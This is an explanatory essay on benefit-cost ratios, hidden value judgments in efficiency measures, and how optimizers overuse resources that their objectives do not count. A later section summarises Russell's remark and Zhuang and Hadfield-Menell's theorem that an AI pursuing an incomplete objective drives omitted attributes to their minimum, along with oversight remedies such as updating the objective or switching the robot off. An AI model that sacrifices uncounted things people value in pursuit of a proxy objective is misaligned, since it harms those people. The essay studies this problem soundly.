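The critical ratio is 2, which is also the shadow price of the resource. One more unit would cover another thirtieth of project 2, adding 2 to the total. A penalty of 2 per unit would give the same selection, with project 2 just breaking even. The ratio in this table divides *net* benefit by the resource, whereas the numerator of Pannell's ratio does not subtract costs drawn from the pool. When the resource is money, the two ratios differ by 1 for every project, so the ranking is the same.

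The resource can also be something other than money. Weinstein and Zeckhauser show that a standard result in statistics, which Neyman and Pearson had proved decades earlier, has the same structure. Suppose a doctor will accept false alarms in at most 5 percent of healthy patients. Treating a test result as a sign of disease catches some of the sick, but it also uses up some of that allowance because some healthy patients get the same result. The doctor catches the most sick patients by ranking each possible result by the share of sick patients who get it divided by the share of healthy patients who get it, then treating results as positive from the top of the ranking until the allowance runs out.

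### Can an analyst manipulate the ratio?

Many official guides criticize the benefit-cost ratio. One common complaint is that a project's sponsor can raise the ratio by moving costs from the denominator to the numerator, as B's sponsor could by reporting 2.6 instead of 2.33. Moving a cost doesn't change net value, because the cost lowers it by the same amount wherever the analyst records it. Pannell attributes the complaint to Australia's Office of Best Practice Regulation in 2009, to a 2011 textbook chapter by Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger, and to guides from the treasuries of Victoria and New Zealand.

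Pannell and four co-authors, in *Benefit-Cost Analysis decision criteria* (2024), call the argument "fallacious". They say the source of the money determines where a cost goes in the ratio, so an analyst who puts it elsewhere has miscalculated.

This answers the claim that the ratio is arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out cheating. If a guide defines the ratio only as benefits over costs, a reader can't tell which of B's two scores is wrong. Naming the pool fixes this, because anyone can then check which account pays. Ranking by net value, the usual alternative, can also do more harm than misplacing a cost. In the example above, misplacing B's outside cost gives up 1 of a possible 8 when the pool is 5, while ranking by net value gives up 6 of a possible 16 when the pool is 10.

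Tim Denne, of the consultancy Covec, raised a harder problem in a comment on the New Zealand Treasury's *Guide to Social Cost Benefit Analysis* (2015). Whether something is a cost *saving* depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose new boilers for a hospital cost 10, bring benefits of 14 and also save 4 in repairs. The net value is 8 wherever the analyst puts the saving, but the ratio is 18/10 = 1.8 if the saving counts as a benefit and 14/6 = 2.33 if it reduces the cost. Under the limited-pool rule, the saving belongs in the denominator if the repair money would have come from the same pool, and in the numerator if the hospital would have paid. The rule doesn't settle whether anyone would have made the repairs at all, which is also a question of fact, but one on which the evidence may be poor.

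The official guides do not agree on the rule. Pannell and Tom Kompas organized a session on it for Australasian agricultural and resource economists. The session outline, AARES's *Decision Criteria for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, describes an audit of 53 textbooks and guidelines. It concludes that every such guideline in Australia and New Zealand needs correcting, though Pannell had earlier said that the 2017 New South Wales guide got the placement right. The audit comes from one side of the dispute. *On the impossibility of using “the correct” cost–benefit aggregation rule* (2020) treats the choice of score as an open problem and reports that most authors prefer net value.

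Some of the disagreement arises because the rules apply to different kinds of decision. In *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2023), the Office of Impact Analysis tells Australian officials to recommend the option with the highest net benefit. Those officials are comparing alternative policies for one problem, including doing nothing, and can adopt only one. The limited-pool rule is for separate projects that an agency could carry out together.

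### Identifying the pool

Which costs belong in the denominator depends on which money is scarce. Australia's transport guidelines, known as ATAP, define two benefit-cost ratios. BCR1 divides benefits by the sum of investment and operating costs. BCR2 subtracts operating costs from benefits and divides the result by investment costs alone.

| Road | Construction | Upkeep | Benefits | BCR1 | BCR2 |
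|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 10 | 40 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| South | 10 | 1 | 28 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

ATAP recommends BCR2 for ranking under a budget limit, because the agency is allocating short-term funds. If this year's construction budget is 10 and later budgets will cover the upkeep, the north road is better, with a net value of 20 compared with 17 for the south road. BCR1 would be right if a single fixed fund had to pay for both construction and upkeep. A fund of 220 could build and maintain eleven roads like the north one, for a net value of 220, or twenty like the south one, for a net value of 340.

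The two ratios are close when upkeep is small, and ATAP expects few serious ranking errors in that case. But BCR2 assumes that upkeep money will be easier to find later than construction money is now. If future maintenance budgets will also be tight, upkeep costs more than its face value, and BCR2 undercounts it.

The Victorian Department of Treasury and Finance's 2013 guide gives the same formula as BCR2 for maximizing the return on scarce capital. Pannell lists this guide among those that repeat the manipulation argument, but the objection in its chapter on the ratio is instead that the ratio favors small projects and early returns. Favoring small projects is not always a mistake when separate projects compete for one pool of money. B and C, each half the size of A, together achieve more with the same money.

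The *Methodological Guidelines* of the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank that ranks development policies, also start from a fixed pool and rank by ratio, but they put more in the denominator. In their example, farming advice costs $5 and raises farmers' revenue by $45 and their costs by $10. The guidelines treat the pool as all the funds available to society, including the farmers' $10, so they compute the ratio as 45/15 = 3 and reject 35/5 = 7, which subtracts the $10 from the revenue instead.

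The guidelines use a ratio, however, because governments in poor countries struggle to raise taxes, borrow and enforce regulation. Suppose such a government has $5 left and could spend it on either the farming advice or a clinic that yields $25 and costs nobody else anything. The clinic's ratio is 5, so it ranks above the advice at 3, even though the advice has a net value of $30 and the clinic only $20. The guidelines' figure of 3 would be right if the farmers' $10 also came from the government's scarce funds, for instance through a loan scheme, because the same $15 could then pay for three clinics with a net value of $60.

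The guidelines' treatment of cash transfers fits the limited-pool rule better. For example, a program hands out $100, spends $5 on administration, and gives the recipients an extra $10 of benefit by steadying their spending. Under the guidelines, the cost is $105 and the benefit is $110, for a ratio of about 1.05. The Australian Treasury leaves transfers out of both sides when giver and recipient value the money equally, which would give 10/5 = 2. Both methods produce a net value of $5. But if the $100 comes from the limited pool, no other project can use it, so leaving it out of a ranking makes the program's ratio almost twice as high as it should be.

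### Where the rule stops working

The simplest failure comes from *indivisible* projects, which an agency has to fund completely or not at all. If C is removed from the first list, ranking by ratio funds B and leaves 5 units unused, for a net value of 9, whereas A would have used the whole pool and produced 10. Pannell considers this a minor problem that trial and error or an integer program (an optimization restricted to whole projects) can fix. It is minor when each project is small relative to the pool, because the ranking falls short of the best result possible with divisible projects by at most part of the value of the one project that doesn't fit. The loss can be serious if that project would take half the budget.

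The rule also fails when projects are *mutually exclusive*, meaning choosing one rules out the others. Pannell's *NPV versus BCR part 2* compares five versions of a single project. The last column adds the ratio of extra benefit to extra cost at each step up in size.

| Version | Benefit | Cost | Net value | Ratio | Ratio of the increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $10 | $190 | 20.0 | – |
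| 2 | $400 | $60 | $340 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | $600 | $160 | $440 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 4 | $800 | $310 | $490 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | $1,000 | $560 | $440 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Version 1 has by far the best ratio but the lowest net value. An agency cannot carry out version 1 several times to use up its budget, so the high ratio is no help. Pannell advises choosing the version with the largest net value that the agency can afford, which is version 4 with a budget of $600 or version 3 with $200.

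That advice assumes the agency can use the money only for this project. If it can spend the remainder elsewhere, ATAP's method is better. The agency sets a cut-off equal to the benefit a dollar would bring in the best project it would otherwise have to turn down. It starts from the cheapest version and moves up as long as the added benefit per added dollar meets the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.5, it stops at version 3, because the next $150 would bring $200 in benefits here but $225 elsewhere. ATAP notes that this is equivalent to multiplying the investment cost by the cut-off and then comparing net values.

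When several constraints bind, no single resource can serve as the denominator. Suppose an agency has 12 units of money and 12 weeks of engineers' time, and can repeat two kinds of project as often as it likes. A survey uses 1 unit of money and 3 weeks. A repair uses 3 units of money and 1 week. Each has a net benefit of 6. Ranking by benefit per unit of money favors surveys, and the engineers run out of time after four, for a total benefit of 24. Ranking by benefit per week favors repairs, and the money runs out after four, also for a total of 24. Three of each would use up both resources and produce a net benefit of 36.

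Weinstein and Zeckhauser's general solution gives each scarce resource its own shadow price. Here both prices are 1.5, so the resources used by each survey or repair are worth 4 × 1.5 = 6, which equals its benefit. The right denominator is therefore a weighted sum of money and time, with weights that depend on the size of the two pools and the projects available. If the agency had 100 weeks of engineers' time, time would no longer limit what it could do. The price of time would fall to zero, and the agency would do best by spending all its money on surveys. However, the agency generally has to solve the whole allocation problem to find these prices, after which it no longer needs to rank the projects.

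Projects that depend on each other cause a similar problem. If a bridge is worth little without its access road, neither has a ratio of its own, and the agency has to evaluate them together.

Finally, the size of the pool may itself be a choice. Pannell treats a cabinet or treasury as having no fixed budget, since it can raise more tax, while the agencies below it have to work with what they receive. For the agency with projects A, B and C, the limit of 10 is a fact, so it is right to fund B and C. By setting that limit, the cabinet decided not to fund A, which would return 20 for another 10. Raising tax has costs beyond the sum collected, and Denne says New Zealand's analysts add 20 percent to account for them. A would then cost 12 and still return 20. The agency's ranking would still be correct, because the agency takes the cabinet's limit as given.

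## When the list of costs is a value judgment

The limited-pool rule determines where an agency should put a cost that falls on outsiders, but not how heavily to count it. Suppose a home-care agency sends nurses to 60 patients a day, and each patient must stay home until the nurse arrives. The agency can choose between two schedules.

| Plan | Visits | Staff hours | Patient waiting hours | Visits per staff hour | Visits per waiting hour |
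|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 90 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 |

Under plan A, the nurses go straight from one visit to the next and can't say when they will arrive, so the average patient waits an hour and a half. Plan B leaves gaps between visits, which lets the nurses keep their appointments and cuts the average wait to half an hour. Plan A is more efficient per staff hour, but plan B is more efficient per hour of patient waiting. The agency's accountant and a patient could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which plan is more efficient.

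### Simon's neutral criterion

The best-known argument that efficiency is neutral comes from the political scientist Herbert Simon, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Simon separated the facts in a decision from the values. He took this distinction from logical positivism, a school of philosophy that admitted into science only statements that are true by definition or that observation can check. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* summarizes his view as saying that an organization has to know both what values it is trying to achieve and how the world works, so that it can tell which actions would achieve them. On this view, once somebody has supplied the values, finding the most efficient way to achieve them is a factual matter.

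Under the efficiency criterion in Simon's *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), an administrator should choose the alternative that achieves the most when costs are equal, and the one that costs the least when achievements are equal. Simon called this a definition of good administration rather than a principle, because it doesn't specify how to achieve more. Luther Gulick, an earlier theorist, had gone further and made efficiency “axiom number one” in administration's scale of values, in a passage quoted in *The Science of Public Administration: Three Problems*.

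Part of the agency's choice fits Simon's account exactly. Suppose a plan C provides the same 60 visits with 25 staff hours and 95 waiting hours. Plan A uses less of both, so anyone who regards both as costs will prefer A to C, however they weigh a nurse's time against a patient's.

The choice between A and B is different. Both plans achieve 60 visits, so Simon's criterion favors the one that costs less, but nobody can tell which that is until somebody decides how many patient hours equal one staff hour. Simon's scheme allows for that number as one of the values somebody has to supply. An accountant who calls plan A more efficient by counting only staff hours has still used such a number, one that values patients' time at zero.

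Simon did not think administrators should look at one criterion alone. In his 1946 essay, he compared that to designing a house for the most closet space and ignoring everything else. He asked researchers to find the right weights by experiment. This could work for his own examples, such as how many subordinates a manager should have, because an experiment can measure how each arrangement affects the organization's results. It could also work for the home-care agency if the agency's only goal were health and waiting mattered only because it delayed treatment. Researchers could then measure how much health an hour of nursing adds and how much an hour of waiting takes away. But waiting also keeps patients from doing other things with their day, and the agency can't determine how much weight to give that by measuring health.

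### Waldo's objection and Simon's reply

Dwight Waldo, another political scientist, rejected the idea that efficiency could be neutral. In *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration* (1952), he argued that no decision is purely factual, because “to choose between alternatives is to introduce values.” He admitted that most authorities at the time disagreed.

Waldo made a broader charge in the same article, and Dubnick (2018) quotes it at length in *Demons, Spirits, and Elephants*. If efficiency has no value content, Waldo argued, then a science of administration centered on efficiency commits its followers to nihilism. He also objected to treating efficiency as the core of the science and democracy as something administrators put up with because they happen to believe in it. According to Dubnick, Waldo feared that a distinction meant for analysis would become a program of action.

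Waldo's first argument is right about decisions, but not about every statement that goes into one. Choosing plan A involves a value, but whether plan A uses ten fewer staff hours is a question of fact. The charge of nihilism applies only to an administrator who follows only efficiency, and Simon's criterion can't be used to recommend anything until somebody has supplied an objective. The fear about practice is harder to dismiss, because an agency that adopts visits per staff hour as its measure may soon forget that anyone chose it.

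Simon replied in the next issue of the *American Political Science Review*. Waldo had praised Simon's results while claiming that Simon reached them only by ignoring his own method. Simon answered that a scientist whose conclusions don't follow from his premises deserves to be “condemned, not flattered.” In the rest of the reply, as Dubnick quotes it, Simon complains that he could not reconstruct Waldo's argument because Waldo left key terms undefined and premises unstated. These complaints about Waldo's prose are fair, but they don't address the worry about what administrators will do with a supposedly neutral measure.

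Waldo replied in the same exchange, Simon, Drucker and Waldo's (1952) comments on *Development of Theory of Democratic Administration*. He now understood Simon to accept that every decision rests partly on values that nobody can prove. That narrowed the dispute, but Waldo still thought it evasive to admit that values are everywhere and then "refuse to deal with them as values." In the home-care case, the evasion would be to note that the choice between A and B depends on a value and say no more about it.

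Waldo and Simon had similar views of what efficiency means. In a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Dwight Waldo*, Waldo says that things are efficient or inefficient only “for given purposes,” and that what is efficient for one purpose may be inefficient for another. A later essay by Simon defines rational behavior as behavior suited to given goals under given constraints. In 1995 Simon received an award named after Waldo and said there had been “no real conflict” between them, only different priorities. Dubnick thinks this understates the split, since most scholars of public administration followed Waldo, while Simon's approach grew into a separate field.

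### Heat from a motor

In *Efficiency*, an article for the website Econlib, the economist Paul Heyne argued that even an engineer's efficiency figures depend on values. Because energy is conserved, all the energy that goes into a machine comes out in some form, and the ratio of physical output to physical input is always one. An engineer who reports a lower figure has counted only the useful output, and which output is useful depends on what somebody wants.

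Suppose a motor in a workshop drives a pump outdoors. For every 1,000 joules of electricity, it delivers 900 joules of motion and gives off 100 joules of heat, so the engineer calls it 90 percent efficient. In winter, the heat warms the workshop and saves 100 joules on an electric heater, so all 1,000 joules are useful to the owner. In summer, the air conditioner has to remove the heat. If it uses one joule of electricity to remove three joules of heat, that takes another 33 joules, and the efficiency falls to 900/1,033, or 87 percent. The motor works the same way in both seasons. An electric heater is 100 percent efficient at producing the same heat that counts as waste in the motor.

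Somebody also has to choose which inputs to count. A heat pump might use 1 joule of electricity to bring in 2 joules of heat from the outdoor air, delivering 3 joules to the room. Its makers divide by the electricity alone and report a figure of 3. Dividing by all the input energy would give 1. Leaving out the outdoor heat is hardly controversial, because nobody was going to use it for anything else and so it has no opportunity cost. Choosing a denominator therefore doesn't always involve a dispute about values.

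Heyne goes too far in calling "technical efficiency" meaningless. Energy is conserved, but its capacity to do work is not. An electric heater turns all its electricity into heat, yet if the room is at 20°C and the air outside is at 0°C, even a perfect engine could turn only about 7 percent of that heat back into work. The rest of the electricity's capacity to do work is lost. We can therefore use physics to calculate an efficiency below one without deciding what is useful, but the owner still has to decide whether capacity to do work is the thing to save.

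The usual reply to Heyne is that the comparison is factual once somebody has stated the purpose. If a second motor delivers 850 joules of motion from the same 1,000 joules of electricity, it is worse than the first for driving a pump, and anyone can confirm this whether or not they care about pumping. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) calls this "pure efficiency", which means meeting an objective at the lowest cost or getting the most of it from a fixed amount of resources.

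Even Bromley (1990), one of the concept's severest critics, accepts in *The Ideology of Efficiency* that once a government has decided to reduce soil erosion, economists can properly advise on the most efficient way to do it. But Bromley doubts that any real policy is a neutral means to an end. Plans A and B both provide 60 visits, and patients care which one the agency uses because they do the waiting. A stated purpose makes the comparison factual only if it covers everything people care about in the means, which reopens the dispute over what to count.

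### Efficiency measured in money

Heyne's argument raises the question of whose valuations to use and how to weigh them. Economists usually measure valuations in money and consider a resource to be in its most efficient use when nobody will pay more to use it differently. The owner of a corner lot can choose between a florist and a gas station by taking the higher bid, even if everyone in town would prefer something slightly different. Heyne defends this approach by arguing that every concept of efficiency needs some measure of value, and that money makes it possible to compare the valuations of many people who will never meet.

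Heyne also explains where the method fails. Nobody charges commuters for clean air or space on the road, so they use both as if they were free. Similarly, the home-care agency pays for nurses' time but gets patients' time for free, so plan A will look better in its accounts even if the patients would gladly pay for plan B.

One remedy is to estimate what the patients would pay. Bromley's main charge, that economic efficiency has "no claim to objectivity," applies to this remedy. Bromley's target is the *potential Pareto improvement* test, under which a change is efficient if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, even if they never do so. Bromley argues that economists treat this test as objective science although its results depend on how a society distributes income.

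Suppose a staff hour costs $30. Plan B then costs the agency $300 more than plan A and saves the patients 60 hours. If the patients are well off and value an hour at $8, the time saved is worth $480 and plan B passes the test. If they are pensioners with little to spend and value an hour at $3, the time saved is worth only $180 and plan A is the efficient choice, even though both groups wait the same number of hours. If the agency already uses plan B for the pensioners, switching to plan A passes the test because the agency could pay them $180 out of the $300 it saves, even if it never does.

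Bromley adds that an economist who says the test *should* decide public policy is making a value judgment, even when most other economists share that belief.

This undermines the claim that adding up everyone's willingness to pay gives a neutral answer. It doesn't make the count of staff hours subjective, and Bromley accepts that dollar estimates can be part of an analysis. He also thinks an economist can be objective by reporting who gains, who loses and how each group sees its new position. Heyne concedes that economic efficiency is not the highest good, but replies that moral intuition can't settle the countless small conflicts over resources that prices settle every day. His reply is a good defense of using prices to allocate corner lots, but it is weaker when patients have no way to bid for a nurse to arrive on time.

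### Costs that nobody writes down

Henry Mintzberg, who studies management, challenged Simon on different grounds in *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?* (2014). He asks readers what comes to mind when they hear that a restaurant is efficient. Most think of fast service, and few think of the food. An “efficient house” suggests low energy bills, though hardly anyone buys a house for those. He concludes that in practice efficiency means *measurable* efficiency, and so favors whatever is easiest to measure.

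Mintzberg had already set out the consequences in a 1982 article, *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”*. Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, so the pursuit of efficiency tends to become cost-cutting. Money costs are easier to measure than social costs, so social costs grow. For the same reason, organizations come to favor the benefits that show up in their accounts.

The home-care agency could make all of these mistakes. Its payroll records staff hours to the minute, but nobody records how long patients wait, and what happens during a visit is even harder to measure. If nurses cut the time for each visit, including travel, from 20 minutes to 15, plan A's score rises from 3 visits per staff hour to 4, even when the nurses no longer have time to check for bedsores.

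Mintzberg supports this with word associations and anecdotes, so it is hard to know how often it happens. Simon could also defend the criterion by answering that an agency that ignores bedsores has misapplied it. Still, Mintzberg gives a reason to expect the errors to be biased in one direction. If agencies left out costs and benefits at random, the omissions might roughly cancel out. But an agency that leaves out whatever is hard to measure will tend to favor plans that cut payroll at the expense of patients.

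Most people can recognize a good visit from a nurse without being able to list what made it good, let alone put numbers on each part. A written objective will therefore tend to omit things that matter, even if its author is honest and has every measuring instrument. Nurses who were not trying to maximize anything might have kept some of those things out of habit, for example by staying to talk to a patient who lives alone. Defenders of efficiency also often argue that if an "efficient" clinic treats people badly, critics should object to its goal, since a clinic that efficiently gave patients everything they wanted would be excellent. The logic is sound, but it assumes that somebody can write the goal down.

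This explains why omissions are likely, but it does not show that agencies do worse when they pursue efficiency. An agency that never counts its staff hours may waste so many that some patients get no visit.

### Testing a disputed cost

A designer can find out how much a disputed cost matters by varying its weight and checking whether the ranking of the options changes. If one option stays ahead at every weight anyone would defend, the dispute makes no difference to the choice. If the ranking changes, the designer should work out the weight at which it does and say who bears the cost.

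With a staff hour at $30, the two plans compare as follows.

| Value of a patient's hour | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | $900 | A |
| $2 | $780 | $960 | A |
| $5 | $1,050 | $1,050 | tie |
| $10 | $1,500 | $1,200 | B |
| $30 | $3,300 | $1,800 | B |

The break-even value of a patient's hour rises with the wage, but it is always the same fraction of the value of a staff hour. Let *s* be the value of a staff hour and *p* the value of a patient's hour. Plan A has the lower total cost when

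20*s* + 90*p* < 30*s* + 30*p*,

which simplifies to *p* < *s*/6. Choosing plan A on total cost therefore implies that a patient's hour is worth less than a sixth of a staff hour. Each patient waits an extra hour so that the agency can save ten minutes of a nurse's time. Some people would accept that trade and others wouldn't, but both can now see what they are arguing about, which they could not from the figure of 3 visits per staff hour.

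The implied rate becomes more precise with more options. Suppose the agency could also adopt a plan D, with 24 staff hours and 60 waiting hours. Plan D is the cheapest when a patient's hour is worth between $4 and $6. An agency that chooses plan A over both B and D therefore values a patient's hour at less than $4. This inference holds only if the agency could have chosen otherwise. If it has just 20 staff hours available, its use of plan A is not evidence of how it values patients' time.

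The designer should also try moving a cost between the numerator and the denominator. Suppose a visit is worth $60 and an hour of a patient's time $10. With staff and waiting costs both in the denominator, plan A scores 3,600/1,500 = 2.4 and plan B scores 3,600/1,200 = 3. If the agency instead subtracts the cost of waiting from the value of the visits and divides by staff hours alone, plan A wins, with (3,600 − 900)/20 = $135 per staff hour against (3,600 − 300)/30 = $110 for plan B.

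This reversal depends on a factual question about what happens to the staff hours that plan A saves. In the first calculation, the agency saves $30 in wages for each hour. In the second, nurses are scarce and use the time to visit other people who need care. With 30 staff hours, plan A could make 90 visits with 135 hours of waiting, while plan B makes 60 visits with 30 hours of waiting. Plan A's 30 extra visits would therefore add 105 hours of waiting, or 3.5 hours per extra visit. If a visit is worth $60, plan A is better as long as a patient's hour is worth less than about $17. Learning that other people need visits raises the break-even value from $5 to about $17, but the agency still has to decide whether a patient's hour is worth more than that.

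Disputed costs also need testing together. Suppose the agency values a patient's hour at $4 and ignores the strain on nurses of working without a break. Plan A is then $60 cheaper than plan B. Raising the value of a patient's hour to $4.50 reduces the difference to $30. Keeping it at $4 but adding $50 to plan A's cost for the strain reduces the difference to $10. Neither change alone alters the ranking, but together they make plan B $20 cheaper.

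The test can't find a cost that nobody has mentioned. The table gives every patient's hour the same value, and a patient who needs insulin before breakfast might object to that. The agency should ask the patients and nurses what is missing before it adjusts the weights.

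## What agents do with resources that are not counted

An agent will use more of a resource that its objective doesn't count if that resource can replace one that is counted, as the home-care agency's plan A did with patients' time.

An agent may use more of an uncounted resource so that it needs less of a counted one. Economists call this *substitution*. Suppose an agent makes √(*ab*) units of output from *a* units of one input and *b* units of another, and has to make 10 units, so *ab* must equal 100. If each input costs 1 per unit, the cheapest choice is 10 of each, at a total cost of 20. Now suppose the objective is output per unit of *a*, and the agent can get up to 1,000 units of *b*. It uses all 1,000, because it then needs only 0.1 of *a*. Its output per unit of *a* rises from 1 to 100, but at the original prices its inputs cost about 1,000 instead of 20.

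Most of that extra *b* saves very little *a*. Going from 100 units of *b* to 1,000 saves only 0.9 units of *a*, but an agent whose objective doesn't count *b* will still do it.

Putting even a rough price on the uncounted input prevents most of the damage. If the objective prices each unit of *a* at 1 and each unit of *b* at *p*, the agent minimizes *a* + *pb* by choosing *a* = 10√*p* and *b* = 10/√*p*, up to the limit on *b*. In the last column below, both inputs are valued at their true price of 1.

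| Price charged for *b* | *a* used | *b* used | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000.1 |

If a designer charges a quarter of the true price for a resource, the resulting cost is 25 percent above the lowest possible, but if the designer charges nothing, it is 50 times the lowest possible.

The damage also depends on how easily one input can replace the other. If every unit of output needs exactly one unit of *a* and one of *b*, extra *b* saves no *a*, so the agent gains nothing by taking more than 10 units of *b*. It still has no reason to avoid wasting *b*.

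### Russell's remark on extreme values

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment for the website Edge. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be very bad if people care about one of those variables. In the example above, *n* is 2, *k* is 1, and the agent pushes *b* to its limit of 1,000.

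The word "often" is an important qualifier in this claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, points out that the claim isn't obviously true. It is likely to hold when maximizing or minimizing the counted variables pushes them to values that would not normally occur, but it may fail when they only have to reach plausible values. An agent told to make 10 units with *at most* 5 of *a* needs only 20 of *b*, while one told to use as *little* of *a* as possible needs all 1,000. Capping the counted resource instead of minimizing it therefore removes much of the pressure on the uncounted one, although the objective does not stop the first agent from using more than 20 of *b*.

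### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that, under certain conditions, leaving something out of an objective must eventually do harm. Their model describes the state of the world with a list of *L* numbers, called attributes. An attribute can be a resource such as clean water, measured by how much is left. A human always prefers more of each attribute, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

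The human can't list all *L* attributes that matter, so the robot's objective includes only *J* of them. The robot changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as the constraint permits. If there is no maximum, it keeps increasing the objective forever.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves in its first theorem that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the state would not be the robot's best.

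This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it would be one. It concerns the set of possible states worth at least *u* to the human, where *u* is any level of utility, however low. If this set is compact (bounded and including its edges) for every *u*, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually drives the human's utility to or below any chosen level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some *u*, the robot can pursue at least one incomplete objective to the end without this guaranteed loss.

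Compactness here roughly means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in a mentioned attribute eventually becomes worth less than what the robot gives up for it. Without diminishing returns, the theorem can fail. Suppose there are two attributes, their sum can't exceed 10, and the human's utility equals that sum. A robot that maximizes the first attribute takes one unit from the second for every unit it adds, so utility stays at 10 however far it goes.

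Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose, for example, that the four attributes start at 1, 5, 5 and 7, for a utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. The robot finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Its own score has risen from 6 to 14.1, but utility has fallen from 18 to 14.1. Along the way, all four attributes could reach 5, which gives the highest possible utility, 20. A designer who checked the system at that point would see improvement on both measures and no sign of the later losses.

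The theorem describes where optimization ends but not how quickly it gets there, and a real agent may stop long before. It also relies heavily on the assumption that all attributes compete. Under that assumption, lowering any attribute always makes room for another, so every unmentioned attribute can serve as the free input *b*. But many things people care about are of no use to a particular agent. A delivery robot can't save electricity by making a library quieter, for example, so it has no incentive to affect the noise there.

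### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove results for three remedies, assuming that the human's utility has no increasing returns and that the constraint is similarly well behaved.

The simplest remedy is to stop the robot from changing any unmentioned attribute. Every gain in its objective is then a gain for the human, provided the objective weighs the mentioned attributes as the human does. In the example, diversity stays at 5 and well-being at 7, while the robot evens out revenue and engagement at about 3.6 each. The human's utility rises from 18 to 19.2. But the robot has to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down, so some researchers have tried penalties meant to cover everything the designer left out.

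The human can instead replace the objective at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute its objective doesn't mention for a tiny gain in one it does. The safest choice with such a robot is to switch it off at once. A guarantee also requires that the robot lower unmentioned attributes no further than its objective requires.

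With a robot of that kind, the human should mention the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the most extra utility per unit of room they take up in the constraint. Revenue comes first in the example because it starts at only 1. Small changes then leave the human better off, but the robot must make them slowly enough for the human to update the objective before they become large. Small changes are no longer guaranteed to help once the mentioned attributes are no more sensitive than the most sensitive unmentioned one.

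Combining the two methods works best. At each step the objective includes the most and least sensitive attributes, which are revenue and well-being in the example, and the robot holds the rest fixed. With engagement and diversity held at 5, the robot lowers well-being from 7 to 5 and raises revenue from 1 to 5, bringing utility to its maximum of 20. In general this takes repeated updates, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process converges to the best state for the human. They acknowledge that both parts are hard to build.

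### Power usage effectiveness

Data centres show how an uncounted resource affects a widely used ratio. Operators judge data centres by *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), which is a centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Lower is better, and a PUE of 1 would mean no energy went to cooling, power conversion or lighting. At a PUE of 1.20, these overheads use 0.20 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses.

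In power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used for computing counts as the output, so an operator who installs servers that do the same work with less power can get a worse score.

| | Old servers | New servers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.00 MW | 0.80 MW |
| Overhead | 0.20 MW | 0.18 MW |
| Total power | 1.20 MW | 0.98 MW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.225 |

After replacing its old servers, the data centre uses 18 percent less power. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total power divided by the power used for computing, still rises because computing uses 20 percent less power and overhead only 10 percent less. An agent told to minimize PUE would put the old servers back.

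PUE works well for its original purpose, comparing cooling and power systems that serve the same computers, but it fails when the agent can also change the computers.

### Trading electricity for water

PUE also leaves out water, which can replace electricity in cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in large buildings. Water carries heat from the rooms to a central plant, and cooling towers outside can release it by evaporation. When the outdoor air is too warm and humid for evaporation to be enough, the plant needs a *chiller*, a refrigeration machine that uses electricity to move heat from the cooler water to the warmer air.

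Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a data centre that gets rid of all its heat this way evaporates roughly 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Suppose the operator of a 1 MW data centre can choose between evaporation and chillers that release their heat through dry radiators.

| Cooling | Overhead | PUE | Water per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporative | 0.10 MW | 1.10 | 1,500 litres |
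| Dry | 0.30 MW | 1.30 | 0 litres |

An operator minimizing PUE chooses evaporation and would do so even if it used ten times as much water. The choice may still be right. Each hour, evaporation saves 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, worth €20 at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and uses 1.5 cubic metres of water. It is therefore worthwhile if a cubic metre of water is worth less than about €13. Water could easily be worth less than that beside a large northern lake and more in a region where farms and towns are running short.

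### What the cooling controllers optimized

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind began applying machine learning to this problem in the 2010s. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the first results. One set of neural networks predicted PUE and recommended settings that would lower it (Google, 2016). Two more sets predicted the centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommendations would not break its operating limits.

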